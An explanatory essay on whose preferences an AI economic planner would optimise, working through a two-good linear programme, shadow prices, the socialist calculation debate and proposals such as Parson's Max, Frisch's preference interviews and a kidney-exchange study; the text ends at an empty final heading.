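# Whose preferences an AI economic planner would optimize, and how to contest them

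## What a planner has to be told before it can plan

Economic planning means deciding who gets what instead of leaving it to buying and selling. The Soviet Union ran most of its economy this way for some sixty years. Large firms plan this way internally, since their departments do not usually bid against each other for resources. Public bodies in market economies allocate a few things that the law bars from sale, such as places in state schools and kidneys for transplant. A planner is the person, body or program that makes these decisions. An AI planner uses an AI system to compute the allocations, either for one good or for a whole economy, though nobody has carried out the proposals for a whole economy.

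A planner needs to know what is possible, including how many machines there are, how much steel is available, and how many hours each product takes. A limit that the plan has to respect is called a constraint. The planner also needs an objective, the quantity that the plan should make as large as possible. The objective is a choice about what the plan is for, so nobody can check it the way an engineer can check a figure for machine-hours at the machine. Facts and choices are hard to separate in an economy with millions of products, so this section starts with an economy that has two.

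### Two goods and two limits

Suppose a country makes only good A and good B, and has 100 machine-hours and 80 tonnes of material each month. A unit of A takes 2 hours and 1 tonne. A unit of B takes 1 hour and 2 tonnes. If A and B also stand for the number of units made, the constraints are:

2A + B ≤ 100 (machine-hours)

A + 2B ≤ 80 (tonnes of material)

Suppose also that people in the north want only A and people in the south want only B. The planner's objective function (its objective written as a formula) is then a × A + b × B, where a and b are weights, numbers that set how much each person, group or criterion counts. Here a is in effect the weight on the north and b the weight on the south.

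On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area. Its corners are no production at all, 50 A alone, 40 B alone, and the plan of 40 A and 20 B that uses up both resources. Because the objective and the constraints are linear, no plan scores higher than the best corner, so the planner only has to compare the corners. At equal weights, the three productive corners score 50, 40 and 60, so the mixed plan is best. At 3:1 they score 150, 40 and 140, and the south gets nothing. At 1:3 they score 50, 120 and 100, and the north gets nothing.

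| Weights (A:B) | Best plan | Value of the objective | Shadow price of a machine-hour | Shadow price of a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 40 A, 20 B | 60 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3:1 | 50 A, no B | 150 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1:3 | no A, 40 B | 120 | 0 | 1.5 |

A shadow price is the amount by which the objective would rise if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. With equal weights, increasing machine-hours from 100 to 101 changes the best plan to 40⅔ units of A and 19⅔ of B. The total rises from 60 to 60⅓, so the extra hour is worth one third. An extra tonne of material is also worth one third. With weights of 3:1, the best plan is 50 units of A, which uses every machine-hour but only 50 of the 80 tonnes. Since 30 tonnes are already idle, the shadow price of another tonne is zero, while another hour yields half a unit of A and adds 1.5 to the objective. With weights of 1:3, the material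 runs out first and 60 machine-hours stand idle, so an extra hour would add nothing.

Shadow prices let a factory manager judge a new product without seeing the rest of the plan. Suppose someone proposes a third good, C, that takes 1 hour and 1 tonne. At equal weights, the resources for one unit of C are worth two thirds, so C is worth making if a unit counts for more than that. But the planner computes shadow prices from the weights, so they are not a neutral measure of scarcity. With the same 80 tonnes of material, a further tonne is worth nothing at weights of 3:1, while at 1:3 it is the only resource worth having more of. Using the shadow prices to defend a set of weights would therefore be circular.

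The weights are also hard to infer from the plan, because every ratio between 1:2 and 2:1 leads to the same 40 A and 20 B. A southerner who saw only the plan could not tell whether the planner had counted her equally with a northerner or at two thirds of one. She could tell from the shadow prices, which at 3:2 (weights of 1.5 and 1) would be two thirds for an hour and one sixth for a tonne. So a planner that publishes its allocations but not its weights or shadow prices leaves out what people would most want to dispute.

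### Kantorovich's method

A problem of this form, with a straight-line objective and straight-line constraints, is a linear programme. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to solve such problems in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide its raw material among its machines to get the most output. His method assigns trial values, which he called resolving multipliers, to the constraints, calculates the plan those values would lead to, and then corrects the values.

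For the two goods at equal weights, the procedure might start by valuing a machine-hour at one half and a tonne at one quarter. A unit of A then uses resources valued at 1.25 but counts for only 1, so it makes a loss, while a unit of B uses resources valued at exactly 1 and breaks even. Only B is made, and 60 machine-hours lie idle because the value on hours was too high and the value on tonnes too low. Swapping the two values makes only A worth producing and leaves 30 tonnes unused. At one third each, both goods break even and a plan exists that uses up both resources. George Dantzig's simplex method, devised in the United States in 1947, reaches the same answer by moving from corner to corner of the set of possible plans.

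Kantorovich later called such values "objectively determined valuations". They are objective in the sense that once someone has fixed the weights, the stocks and the recipes, the valuations follow by arithmetic and no official can bargain over them. But three officials with different weights would get three sets of valuations, each objective in this sense, and would disagree about whether a tonne of material is worth anything. Kantorovich began his calculations after the plywood trust had told him what it wanted more of.

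### The socialist calculation debate

Economists had begun arguing about how to value machine-hours and tonnes two decades earlier. In 1920, as the free-market advocacy group FEE recounts, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published the article that opened the socialist calculation debate. He argued that because a socialist state owns all the machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without prices, he argued, the state cannot tell whether a method that saves labour but uses more steel is cheaper than one that does the reverse. Mises granted that the administration might know which goods people most urgently needed, the first column of the table, but denied that it could value the means of producing them, which the last two columns cover.

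The best-known reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange in the 1930s. Economic theory already explained how markets find prices by imagining an auctioneer who calls out a price for every good, raises it where demand exceeds supply, lowers it where supply exceeds demand, and repeats this until the two match. Lange proposed that a planning board do the same for machines and materials. State firms would take the board's prices as given and produce accordingly, and the board would correct its prices by trial and error, much as in the search for the two multipliers above. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) recounts the accompanying promise that planners could at least reproduce what a market would have done, and could then try to improve on it. To improve on the market, however, planners need a standard for what counts as better, and trial-and-error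 pricing does not supply one.

Friedrich Hayek, who had taken Mises's side, shifted the dispute in 1945 by arguing that the data for the calculation are never "'given' to a single mind", a line the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) quotes. In the two-good example, suppose a machinist finds a way to make A in an hour and a half instead of two. At equal weights, the best plan is now 60 A and 10 B, worth 70. A planner still using the old figure orders 40 and 20, worth 60, and wastes 20 machine-hours a month. The machinist may have no reason to report the discovery, or may be unable to put it into words. In Hayek's account, a market copes better because the workshop can use the discovery at once, and people who never hear about it can still respond to the change in A's price. Acemoglu reads this as a case for decentralised decisions in general, of which the market is one form.

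### How much of this a better computer could change

Solving the plan is the part of planning that computers have plainly made easier. Mises Wire, a publication of another free-market group, repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that, with the help of computers, a fully balanced and detailed plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years. The joke is second-hand and not an estimate, but the difficulty was real and has since shrunk. Commercial software now handles linear programmes with millions of variables. Lange anticipated this in an essay of the 1960s, where he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* discusses his remark. A feature published by the IMF (2025) notes the irony that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. One collapse with many causes is weak evidence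 about what computers can do for a planner, though it does count against the idea that their arrival would be enough to make planning work.

Hayek's machinist is a harder case. A planner could put sensors on the machine and notice that A now takes less time. Whether a planner could gather enough of an economy's knowledge this way is an open factual question, and most of the 2026 debate is about it.

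More computing power and better data would not give the planner its weights. Suppose it had unlimited computing power, like the imaginary AI agent in the thought experiment *Max*, along with a complete and current file on every machine and a perfect forecast of what each northerner and southerner wants. It could then reject every wasteful plan. For example, it would reject 30 A and 20 B, since 40 A and 20 B gives the north more and the south no less. The plans left would form the outer edge of what is possible, from 50 A alone through 40 A and 20 B to 40 B alone, where one region gains only when the other loses. Economists call such plans efficient, or Pareto optimal. The data do not single out one of them, because they differ only in how the north fares against the south.

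A machine might also learn the weights from votes, surveys or the past decisions of governments, but somebody would still have to decide whose votes, which survey questions and which governments to learn from, and how to combine them. Markets also give weights to people's wants, roughly in proportion to the money behind them, though no official ever wrote those weights down. Better computing can show people the consequences of each set of weights before they choose, which is valuable to anyone who wants to argue about the objective.

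### The revival of 2026

Enthusiasm for planning with data predates current AI systems. Evgeny Morozov's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* describes a pro-capitalist book whose authors expected data to replace prices as the main organising principle of the economy. Language models then brought the idea to a wider audience in the 2020s.

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, argued that if AI fulfils even part of what its makers promise, it might serve a socialist planned economy of the kind that "was never remotely realistic — until now". The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning, whose members are sympathetic to planning, posted an extract under the heading *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). In the passages that his critics quote, Sandbu reasons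 that AI can collect prices and quantities on a vast scale, and may eventually do without prices by predicting who wants what and who can produce it at what cost. The investment firm APG, in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), thought the column raised a question worth asking, since the traditional objection to central planning was that no planner could gather enough information.

The economist Craig Pirrong replied on his blog, Streetwise Professor, with *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, which is abusive in tone but makes several good arguments. Pirrong grants that an AI system might use a person's income and past purchases to predict which car they would buy. It is much less likely to know how that person would trade leisure against consumption, which is private and may change from one day to the next. Production also keeps changing as machines break and workers find better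 ways to use them, and much of what workers learn stays in their heads. Firms use accounting systems and pay schemes partly to draw out what their employees know. They still struggle to do so, and there is no obvious reason why a larger organisation would find it easier.

Pirrong's strongest objection is that an AI planner would eliminate the source of its data. Sandbu's AI learns about wants and costs from the prices people pay and accept, but if it took over allocation, those transactions would stop. Historical records alone seem to me an inadequate answer if the planner abolishes all markets, because they would go out of date. The objection is weaker against a mixed arrangement like Lange's, in which households still shop with money and a planning board handles only machines and materials. It is also weaker against a planner that asks people what they want instead of inferring it from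 purchases, though people may have reason to misstate their wants.

Others have sided with Hayek, some more strongly than others. Robson and Tosi, in a text on a University at Buffalo site, hold that AI systems lack the right information at the right time and suggest that they always will, though the limits of present systems are weak evidence for that prediction. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, makes the weaker claim that AI may well improve planning inside firms, platforms and governments, so long as competition and prices surround it. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted the AI company Thinking Machines, which cited Hayek for the view that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not a lack of intelligence. The economist who blogs as DBx at Cafe Hayek (2026) reproduced the passage with approval.

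According to *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), a summary by the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, *The Economist* reported in August 2026 that Chinese economists were seriously considering AI as a way to prevent the shortages common under Soviet-style planning. The economists, some of whom have ties to state planning, hope AI would match supply to demand where the Soviet planning agency could not. *ИИ-коммунизм* also warns that giving the state so much power would be a serious danger even if the calculations worked, and that nobody knows whether the machines would act in people's interests.

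The former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis describes a different Chinese argument in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*. The Marxist economists he describes expect robots to make goods so abundant that their exchange value almost vanishes. If machine-hours and material were both unlimited, a planner would not need to solve the calculation problem, because every shadow price in the table would be zero and north and south could each have all they wanted. But land and ore would still be limited even if robots replaced most labour. Varoufakis ends by asking whether the Chinese state would use the gains for human flourishing or a parasitic elite would keep them.

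Morozov has meanwhile moved on from the old debate over calculation. INDEP's *Recording Of Socialism After AI Talk By Evgeny Morozov Uploaded* (2026) summarizes his lecture at the London School of Economics as arguing that neoliberalism long ago shifted the contest from calculation to creativity and experiment, and that socialists lack a theory of how people act through technology. If he is right, a planner that satisfied every existing want at the lowest cost would still miss something, because people form new wants by trying things out. That would also make it harder to write the planner's objective once and leave it unchanged.

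### What programs allocate today

No AI system runs a national economy. The nearest thing to Lange's board in daily use is probably the electricity grid, an example Pirrong raises. In much of the United States, an independent operator collects offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each location, for periods that can be as short as five minutes. It uses them to solve a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, because a power station is either on or off. The solution is a schedule of which stations should run, and the operator revises it as conditions change. The price at each location is in essence a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there.

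This is central allocation by computer, and it works at the scale of whole regions, but only for electricity, which engineers can meter exactly. People specify the problem in full, and buyers and producers state their own terms, so the program does not have to infer what anyone wants. Ride-hailing firms use learned models to send drivers to passengers. Public authorities use simpler programs, often just a matching procedure or a points formula, to assign school places, rank patients for organs and order housing queues.

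The grid operator also doesn't have to set the weights, the hardest input, because bidders supply them. It values a megawatt-hour at the dollar amount a bidder will pay for it. An authority that allocates kidneys or school places has ruled out payment, so it has to get its weights from somewhere else.

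## Deciding whose preferences count

The grid operator in effect counts buyers' preferences, weighted by how much they are willing to spend. An authority that wants a different result has to decide who else to listen to. It could listen to users, who live with a service whether or not they paid for it, or to voters, who have an equal say in public decisions. Experts may know better than either group what a decision will lead to, and the officials who run the system have their own priorities. A plan also affects people who neither buy nor vote, such as children, foreigners and future generations.

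### Buyers and consumer sovereignty

The case for counting buyers' preferences rests on consumer sovereignty, a term the economist W. H. Hutt coined in 1936. Rothenberg's *Consumer Sovereignty* defines it as the principle that we ought to judge any economy by how well it fulfils its consumers' wants. Defenders of the principle argue that each person knows best what they want. Purchases are also an easy source of information about those wants, since people make them anyway and lose money if they choose badly.

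Consumer sovereignty does not require a free market, though people often use it to defend one. A central authority could find out by questionnaire what people want and produce exactly that, without giving them any choice in the matter. In Rothenberg's terms, these consumers would be sovereign without being free to choose. The reverse would be true if the authority made whatever it liked and then let people shop freely, at prices set to sell everything it had made.

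Consumer sovereignty is also an incomplete objective. It rules out wasteful plans but gives a planner no way to weigh the north's gain against the south's loss, and economists have never agreed on what to add to it.

In *Algorithmic Central Planning*, Pałka (2020) takes seriously the possibility that a planner could serve people's wants better than a market does. So far nobody has had to choose between freedom and welfare, because market societies have done better on both. If planning became more efficient, Pałka expects that many people would happily trade some freedom for comfort and convenience, and that a kind of authoritarianism could arrive without anyone imposing it. He presents this as one possible future, without claiming it is the most likely. A planner could therefore satisfy consumers fully and still give them grounds to object, such as their loss of freedom.

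Purchases are an imperfect guide to wants. Buyers of a house or a dangerous operation may be badly informed, and a single mistake can ruin them. Addicts buy things they wish they did not want. Advertising raises a deeper difficulty, because sellers may be creating the wants they then satisfy. Rothenberg observes that if wants are that easy to shape, there is little reason to organise production around them, since it might be cheaper to make whatever is easy to make and persuade people to like it.

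Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, add that supply may match desire either because producers adjusted to people or because people adjusted to what they could get. Residents of a town without buses buy cars, move closer to work or stop going out in the evening. An AI planner that learned from their spending could infer that they had little use for buses.

### Purchases as votes

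Even well-informed buyers do not count equally. Suppose a planner has one unit of a good to allocate. A person with an income of 100,000 a year would pay 500 for it, and a person with an income of 10,000 would pay 200. An auctioneer would sell it to the richer person.

To compare how much the unit would benefit each person, the planner has to assume how much money is worth to each of them. One common assumption is that the value of a little extra money is proportional to one divided by a person's income, which makes it worth ten times as much to the poorer person here. The richer person then gains 500/100,000, or 0.005, and the poorer person gains 200/10,000, or 0.02, which is four times as much. The ranking holds even if the assumption is inexact, as long as money is worth more than two and a half times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one.

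If the planner gives her the unit, it may still be better to let her sell it, because both of them could gain. They might agree on a price of 350, which is worth about 0.035 to her, compared with 0.02 for the good itself. He would pay 350 for something he values at 500. Economists who favour prices argue from cases like this that a government should give poor people money and let everybody buy. That is a good argument if the government does transfer the money, but it doesn't help with allocating kidneys or school places.

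### Users, voters and experts

The people who pay for a service are often not the people who use it. A television sponsor, for example, mainly cares whether viewers buy its product, though viewers may think of watching a programme as a vote for it. Users know things that the payer cannot easily see, such as how long patients wait at a clinic. But users also have reason to ask for more of a service than they would buy if they paid the full cost themselves. A planner who consults only current users will also miss the people the service turned away.

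The main advantage of voting is that it counts each adult equally, whatever their income, but it doesn't measure well how much a decision matters to each person. If northerners outnumber southerners in the two-good economy and everyone votes for their own consumption, the result is 50 A and no B. The south could have 20 B if the north gave up only 10 A, but a southerner's vote counts the same however badly she needs B.

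Governments can sometimes serve consumers by overruling their individual choices. Rothenberg gives the example of rationing in a national emergency, when everybody wants a coordinated effort that no one can organise alone. The government then acts for consumers much as a doctor acts for a patient, but only if it is representative.

Doctors are also the best case for deferring to experts. Patients let doctors choose the treatment because doctors know more about how to reach the goal the patient has set. That knowledge does not entitle doctors to choose the goal. Experts with authority over quality can also use it for private advantage. In the United States, licensing began with services like medicine, where one bad practitioner can do lasting harm. It later spread to dry cleaning, barbering and photography, where it appealed largely because it kept competitors out.

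### People who neither buy nor vote

A factory's customers may be happy with its products while its smoke drifts over people who have never heard of it. The case for counting those people's preferences is that the plan affects them, but somebody has to represent them. Parents speak for their children, usually with affection, but a parent's interests can differ from a child's. Foreigners can speak for themselves, but they have no vote in the country that makes the plan. Nobody can ask later generations what they want, so it is hard to contradict anyone who claims to represent them.

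One way to protect outsiders is to add a constraint to the plan and leave the objective unchanged. Suppose that making B pollutes a river that flows into a neighbouring country, and a constraint limits production of B to 10 units. At equal weights, the best plan becomes 45 A and 10 B, and the value of the objective falls from 60 to 55. Citizens can see this loss and debate whether it is too much to give up to protect the neighbours. They do not first have to agree on how much a foreigner's welfare counts relative to their own, although choosing a limit of 10 over one of 5 or 15 implies a rough answer.

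### Planners' preferences

Planners' preferences are the priorities of the officials who run a planning system, as distinct from those of consumers or voters. In the Soviet Union, these priorities largely determined the plan, though such officials rarely present themselves as one interest among others. According to Ericson's *Planners' Preferences*, the economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in a 1961 study of Soviet national income to express the idea that the Communist Party leadership, rather than consumers, directed the economy.

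One argument for letting leaders set the objective is that they can pursue aims no shopper can achieve alone, such as clean air or national defence. In practice, Ericson writes, planners' preferences seem mostly to have reflected the interests of the dictator and later of the ruling elite. Sometimes they were only justifications for decisions already made.

When Bergson tried to measure how efficient Soviet planning was, he faced the problem that any decision could be justified afterwards. Stalin's planners chose heavy industry when the public might have preferred bread and shoes. Desai writes in *Abram Bergson* that a scholar who judged the planners by their own political aims could call any allocation efficient. In the two-good economy, making 50 A and no B is a serious mistake at equal weights but exactly right at 3:1. An observer who infers the weights from the plan will therefore find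 that every plan on the outer edge of what is possible was the best one. Bergson kept consumers' preferences as his standard and assumed that the planners' preferences had the same structure. Desai calls this solution imperfect but workable. It let Bergson measure output, but it assumed away the conflict between what Stalin wanted and what the public wanted.

An engineer who trained an AI planner on officials' past decisions would face the same problem. The weights that best fit those decisions might reflect what the officials wanted, or mistakes they would want to undo.

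Bergson (1972), in *The Comparative National Income of the USSR and the United States*, distinguishes between comparing what two countries can produce and comparing how well off their people are, and addresses only production. Even so, his estimates for 1955 suggest how much the two comparisons can differ. Valued in dollars, total Soviet output was 45 per cent of the American level, defence was 79 per cent and household consumption was 27 per cent. Valuing everything in roubles lowers all three percentages but leaves them in the same order.

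In *The “Welfare Standard” and Soviet Consumers*, Collier estimated how much consumers lost. He used the spending patterns of twelve market economies to estimate what Soviet households would have bought in 1976, at Soviet prices, if the shops had stocked all they wanted. They would have spent about 490 roubles a head on food, rather than the 380 or so they actually spent, and 67 on drinks rather than 149. They presumably spent so much on drinks in part because there was little else to buy. By his calculation, households would have given up about 12 per cent of their spending to be able to buy what they liked with the rest. The method assumes that Soviet citizens had much the same tastes as Austrians or Italians. It also cannot distinguish goods planners did not want to provide from goods they meant to provide but failed to.

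### McAllester's automated economy

Some recent proposals go back to counting buyers' preferences. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) imagines an economy in which machines do all the work, including management. The economy's objective is total consumption weighted by market price, or the sum of pᵢxᵢ over all goods, where xᵢ is the amount of good i that reaches consumers and pᵢ is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. People still shop with money, and McAllester likens their purchases to votes on what to produce.

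Goods that never reach a shop, such as the engines that go into cars, have no consumer price, so the optimisation gives them shadow prices. McAllester adapts a result of Kantorovich's to show that a plan passes his test of optimality exactly when every production process in use breaks even at these prices and no idle process would make a profit. A central computer and many profit-seeking AI agents would therefore be working toward the same condition.

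The objective must be worded carefully because prices change with output. If 100 loaves sell at 1 each and 80 would sell at 2, a planner told to raise the market value of the bread supply could do so by baking less. McAllester's test is whether any small change in output would be worth more at current prices. This avoids the problem because extra loaves always add to a plan's value at those prices.

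The obvious objection is that rich people get more votes. McAllester concedes this, and adds that poor people's needs are more pressing and may deserve extra weight. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, then sets fairness aside to develop the mathematics. Equal incomes would largely answer the objection. If the two bidders for the single unit each had 55,000 and offered the same shares of income as before, their bids would be 275 and 1,100, and the unit would go to the person who was previously poorer. But McAllester recognises that a sick person would still be worse off than a healthy person with the same income.

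The designer of a fully automated economy would soon have to decide whose preferences count. Nobody would earn a wage, so people's money would have to come from owning the machines or from a government. Whoever decided how much money each person received would also decide how much that person's preferences counted.

### Parson's three versions of Max

Edward Parson's *Max*, the thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, starts from market failures, such as prices that don't reflect pollution and powerful firms that can overcharge. Parson considers three ways the AI might run production, all of which leave people free to decide what to consume.

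In the version Parson calls Quantity Max, the AI tells each firm what inputs it will receive and what it must deliver. Perfect computation would make all the orders fit together, but Parson rejects this version because human managers would have to carry them out. Managers know things about their firms that the AI does not, and they have their own interests, so they could meet a quota while lowering quality, skimming off materials or mistreating their staff. More detailed orders would leave them less room to do this, but would also remove the point of having human managers. Parson also thinks Quantity Max would violate liberty, since it compels firms to produce and might compel people to work.

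Price Max sets prices and lets firms decide what to make. Managers who keep some of the profit then have a reason to look for cheaper inputs and better products. But the AI has to work out every price that a market would have produced. Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, avoids most of that work. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and the AI adds a tax or subsidy for effects on other people, so petrol would cost more and vaccination less. Parson finds this the most promising of the three.

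To set the taxes, Max needs to know how much each effect matters to people. Parson does not think it can learn this from purchases alone, because people smoke or fail to save and later regret it. He therefore gives everyone a personal AI assistant, Mini-Max, which watches what its owner does and asks about her hopes, her feelings about past choices and what she would choose in imagined situations. It uses her answers to build and keep revising a model of her considered interests, as distinct from her impulses. It passes on to Max only what bears on her economic dealings and on the harm that other people's dealings do to her, and keeps the rest private. Max might use the information to make her third drink of the evening expensive, but she could still buy it.

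Max then has to add up everyone's welfare. By default, each person's welfare counts equally, though Parson allows that the worst-off may deserve more weight. He reduces the remaining choices to four numbers: how strongly to favour worse-off people, how much to discount the future, how cautiously to treat risk, and how to weigh material consumption against things like a healthy environment. A legislature could enact and revise these numbers, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could choose them.

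Each of the four has a large effect. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit a century from now counts for 37 per cent of the same benefit today, and at 3 per cent it counts for only 5 per cent. By raising the rate from 1 to 3 per cent in a single amendment, a legislature could cut the claims of people not yet born, who cannot vote, by six-sevenths.

Parson himself raises the serious objection that if Max may tax a firm for making its workers miserable, officials or a majority of voters may want it to tax grumpy people or followers of an unpopular religion. An AI that can adjust every transaction individually would make such persecution easy. Parson's answer is to limit the political agenda to the four numbers, which are too coarse for anyone to use against a particular person or in favour of a particular firm. But this does not restrict whoever has to put the reports of millions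 of assistants on a common scale and decide whether a baby or a foreigner has an assistant at all. Parson admits that many technical steps lie between the democratic choice and the daily operation, and that insiders would love to influence them quietly.

### Labour tokens and votes

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since the early 1990s that computers make socialist planning workable. Their plan would give buyers more equal purchasing power by paying workers in tokens for the hours they work, after tax. People could not lend tokens or pass them on, because the shop would cancel each one on payment. Shops would set prices that clear the shelves, and planners would compare those prices with the labour that each good takes. If a coat took 10 hours to make and sold for 14 tokens, planners would order more coats, and if it sold for 7 they would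 order fewer. Voters would decide how to divide total labour between private consumption, public services and investment.

Buyers choose among consumer goods, while voters decide how much goes to everything else. Differences in purchasing power shrink to roughly the differences in hours worked, although people who cannot work depend on what voters grant them.

Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, objects that such plans start from a table of existing products and their inputs. A planner who began with the 2023 table would end up in 2030 with a perfect 2023 economy. People can spend tokens only on things that somebody has already thought of. Samothrakis reports that Cockshott and Cottrell reply by placing innovation outside the planning system and treating it as a matter of how quickly industry adopts scientific discoveries. That seems a reasonable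 answer for better ways of making coats, but a weaker one for products that nobody has yet imagined wanting.

### Councils that negotiate the plan

Albert and Hahnel want people to have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Households would belong to a neighbourhood council, which would belong to a ward council, and so on through city and state to the nation. In a 1992 article that Sarah Skwire quotes at Econlib, they justify these levels by noting that the colour of a person's underwear concerns almost nobody else, the shrubbery on a block concerns the block, and the ozone layer concerns humanity. Consumers' councils would propose what they want to use, and workers' councils would propose what they are willing to make. A board would publish estimates of what each item costs society, and the councils would revise their proposals until planned production matched planned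 consumption.

Skwire counts at least five levels of councils and foresees endless meetings in which members trade favours and power passes to whoever has the most free time or the loudest voice. If so, the councils would give less weight to the preferences of a parent of small children who works night shifts than to those of a retired lawyer.

The design partly answers this objection, because councils mostly exchange written proposals and a household whose requests fit its income does not have to defend them to its neighbours. One of Skwire's readers also pointed out that legislatures and multinational firms already decide many things through layers of committees. But most people on those committees attend as part of their job, which would not be true of consumers' councils.

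Hahnel, responding to critics, argues that workers' councils would have reasons to innovate. A council that raised the social benefit of its output relative to the cost would find it easier to get its proposals accepted, and its members could take the gain as lighter work. Samothrakis considers it debatable at best whether such incentives would be enough without the right support and politics.

### Benanav's refusal of a single measure

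The first commenter at Econlib asked, "Optimize for what?" Cottrell and Cockshott had suggested in a 1993 article, which Skwire also quotes, that a planning computer might work like a nervous system and reach good decisions without maximising any single number.

In *Beyond Capitalism I*, the historian and social theorist Aaron Benanav (2025) argues that an economy should pursue several aims at once rather than collapse all social values into one monetary measure. People care about ecological sustainability, security, meaningful work and a say in decisions, but the institutions that govern investment treat these as limits on the pursuit of revenue. He would split money into credits for consumption and points for production, so that nobody could turn business success into private wealth. Markets would remain under different rules, and democratically elected boards, one for each sector, would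 direct investment and judge its returns in cleaner energy, better care or shorter working hours.

In *Beyond capitalism*, a summary of his work, Benanav (2026) argues that the most serious challenge is how to move beyond capitalism, since an economy might collapse during the transition. He proposes a sequence of large reforms, each of which shifts the balance of power and makes the next one possible.

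A more basic doubt about the boards is that refusing a single measure may only hide the weights they use. A board that spends its points on cleaner energy and leaves hospital waiting times as they are has weighed one against the other, even if nobody wrote down a number. Benanav's side can fairly reply that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on how much each aim is worth. In the two-good economy, a board member who counts the north double and one who counts the south double can both vote for 40 A and 20 B. But the best plan changes at 3:1, and a member who uses that weighting will want to know what weights the others are using.

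## Finding out what people want

A planner that has decided to count northerners and southerners equally still has to learn what they want. It can watch what they buy, ask them, make them choose between pairs of cases, or have an AI system predict their answers. These methods can give different results for the same person, so the choice of method affects the weights.

### Purchases and surveys

Purchases are good evidence of what buyers want, but they show nothing about demand for goods that nobody sells, such as a clean river, and little about what people with no money want. They are hard to game when each buyer is one among millions, but easier when someone acts on an individual's record. A shopper who knows that an AI planner sets her price from her past purchases has a reason to look reluctant to buy. Groups can also buy to send a signal, as pop fans do when they buy several copies of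 a single to push it up the charts.

A survey can include questions about the river, but respondents lose nothing by exaggerating. Suppose a council asks five households to rate a possible bus stop from 0 to 10, and will build it if the average reaches 6. Four of them give ratings that average 5. If the fifth gives her honest rating of 7, the average is 5.4 and the stop isn't built. If she answers 10, the average is 6 and it is. Neighbours who would rather keep the parking spaces have the same reason to answer 0. People can't exaggerate if they are only asked which of two things they prefer, though they can still lie about which one it is.

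### Frisch's interviews with politicians

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics, wanted to use questions of this kind to derive an objective function from politicians' answers, which he called a preference function. He described three stages in a lecture from the early 1970s, available online from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. An economist first guesses the function from what he knows of a party's politics, then interviews its politicians to improve the guess. Finally, he computes the best plan under that function and shows it to them. If they dislike it, he adjusts the function and tries again until they either approve the plan or accept that they can't get any closer to what they want.

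In each interview question, the economist asks a minister to choose between two packages. Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment could range from 2 to 6 per cent and growth from 2 to 4 per cent. He first offers her either 2 per cent unemployment with 2 per cent growth or 6 per cent unemployment with 4 per cent growth. If she chooses the first package, he raises its unemployment to 4 per cent and asks again. If she now switches to the second package, he lowers the first package's unemployment to 3 per cent. If she then switches back, he raises it to 3.5 per cent.

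Each answer halves the remaining range, so he soon nears the point where she does not care which package she gets. Frisch observed that people take longer to answer as they approach it, and suggested timing them with a stopwatch. If the minister reaches that point at 3.5 per cent, she would accept 2.5 points more unemployment for 2 points more growth. A point of growth then weighs 1.25 times as much as a point of unemployment, at least within this range.

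Frisch insisted that politicians answer as if Santa Claus were bringing the packages. A minister who thinks about which policies would produce each package mixes her wants with her theories of the economy. Frisch defended the rule in the proceedings of a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, noting that politicians do not know econometrics in depth. The economist's model was supposed to supply that knowledge.

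The method avoids a problem with inferring weights from officials' past decisions, which is that their mistakes can be taken for preferences. But it measures only planners' preferences. Frisch said he meant the preference function of whoever actually held power, whether a junta or a parliament, and he developed the method partly in conversation with leaders including Nehru and Nasser. He thought it would at least force each party to admit publicly what its priorities led to.

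Frisch also wanted parliament to merge the parties' preference functions into one, which would give each party a reason to overstate its case. He hoped that a skilful interviewer could get what he needed without the politicians noticing. His own mathematics provides a more dependable check. Once the economist knows how a minister weighs growth against unemployment, and unemployment against the trade balance, he can calculate how she should weigh growth against the trade balance. Frisch used this to ask fewer questions, but an interviewer could ask the extra question anyway and compare her answer with the calculation. A mismatch would expose careless lying, but a minister could still lie consistently.

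### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to choose between paired options. A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when each has a willing donor whose kidney they cannot use. A program looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, but often several sets tie, and someone has to decide how to choose among them.

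The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which attributes of a patient a policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty said it should consider age, perhaps partly because the question gave age as an example. The researchers kept age, drinking habits and general health, and used two versions of each to create eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then each decided who should get the kidney in all 28 possible pairs. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94 per cent of her comparisons, while a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6 per cent.

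The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each type of patient, and used the scores only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, the program found kidneys for the top type nearly twice as often as for the bottom type. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results barely changed. The size of the scores would matter much more if a planner had to choose between saving one favoured patient and saving two others. Freedman and colleagues refused to use the scores for that, because they had never asked anyone to make that choice.

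### Turning choices into weights

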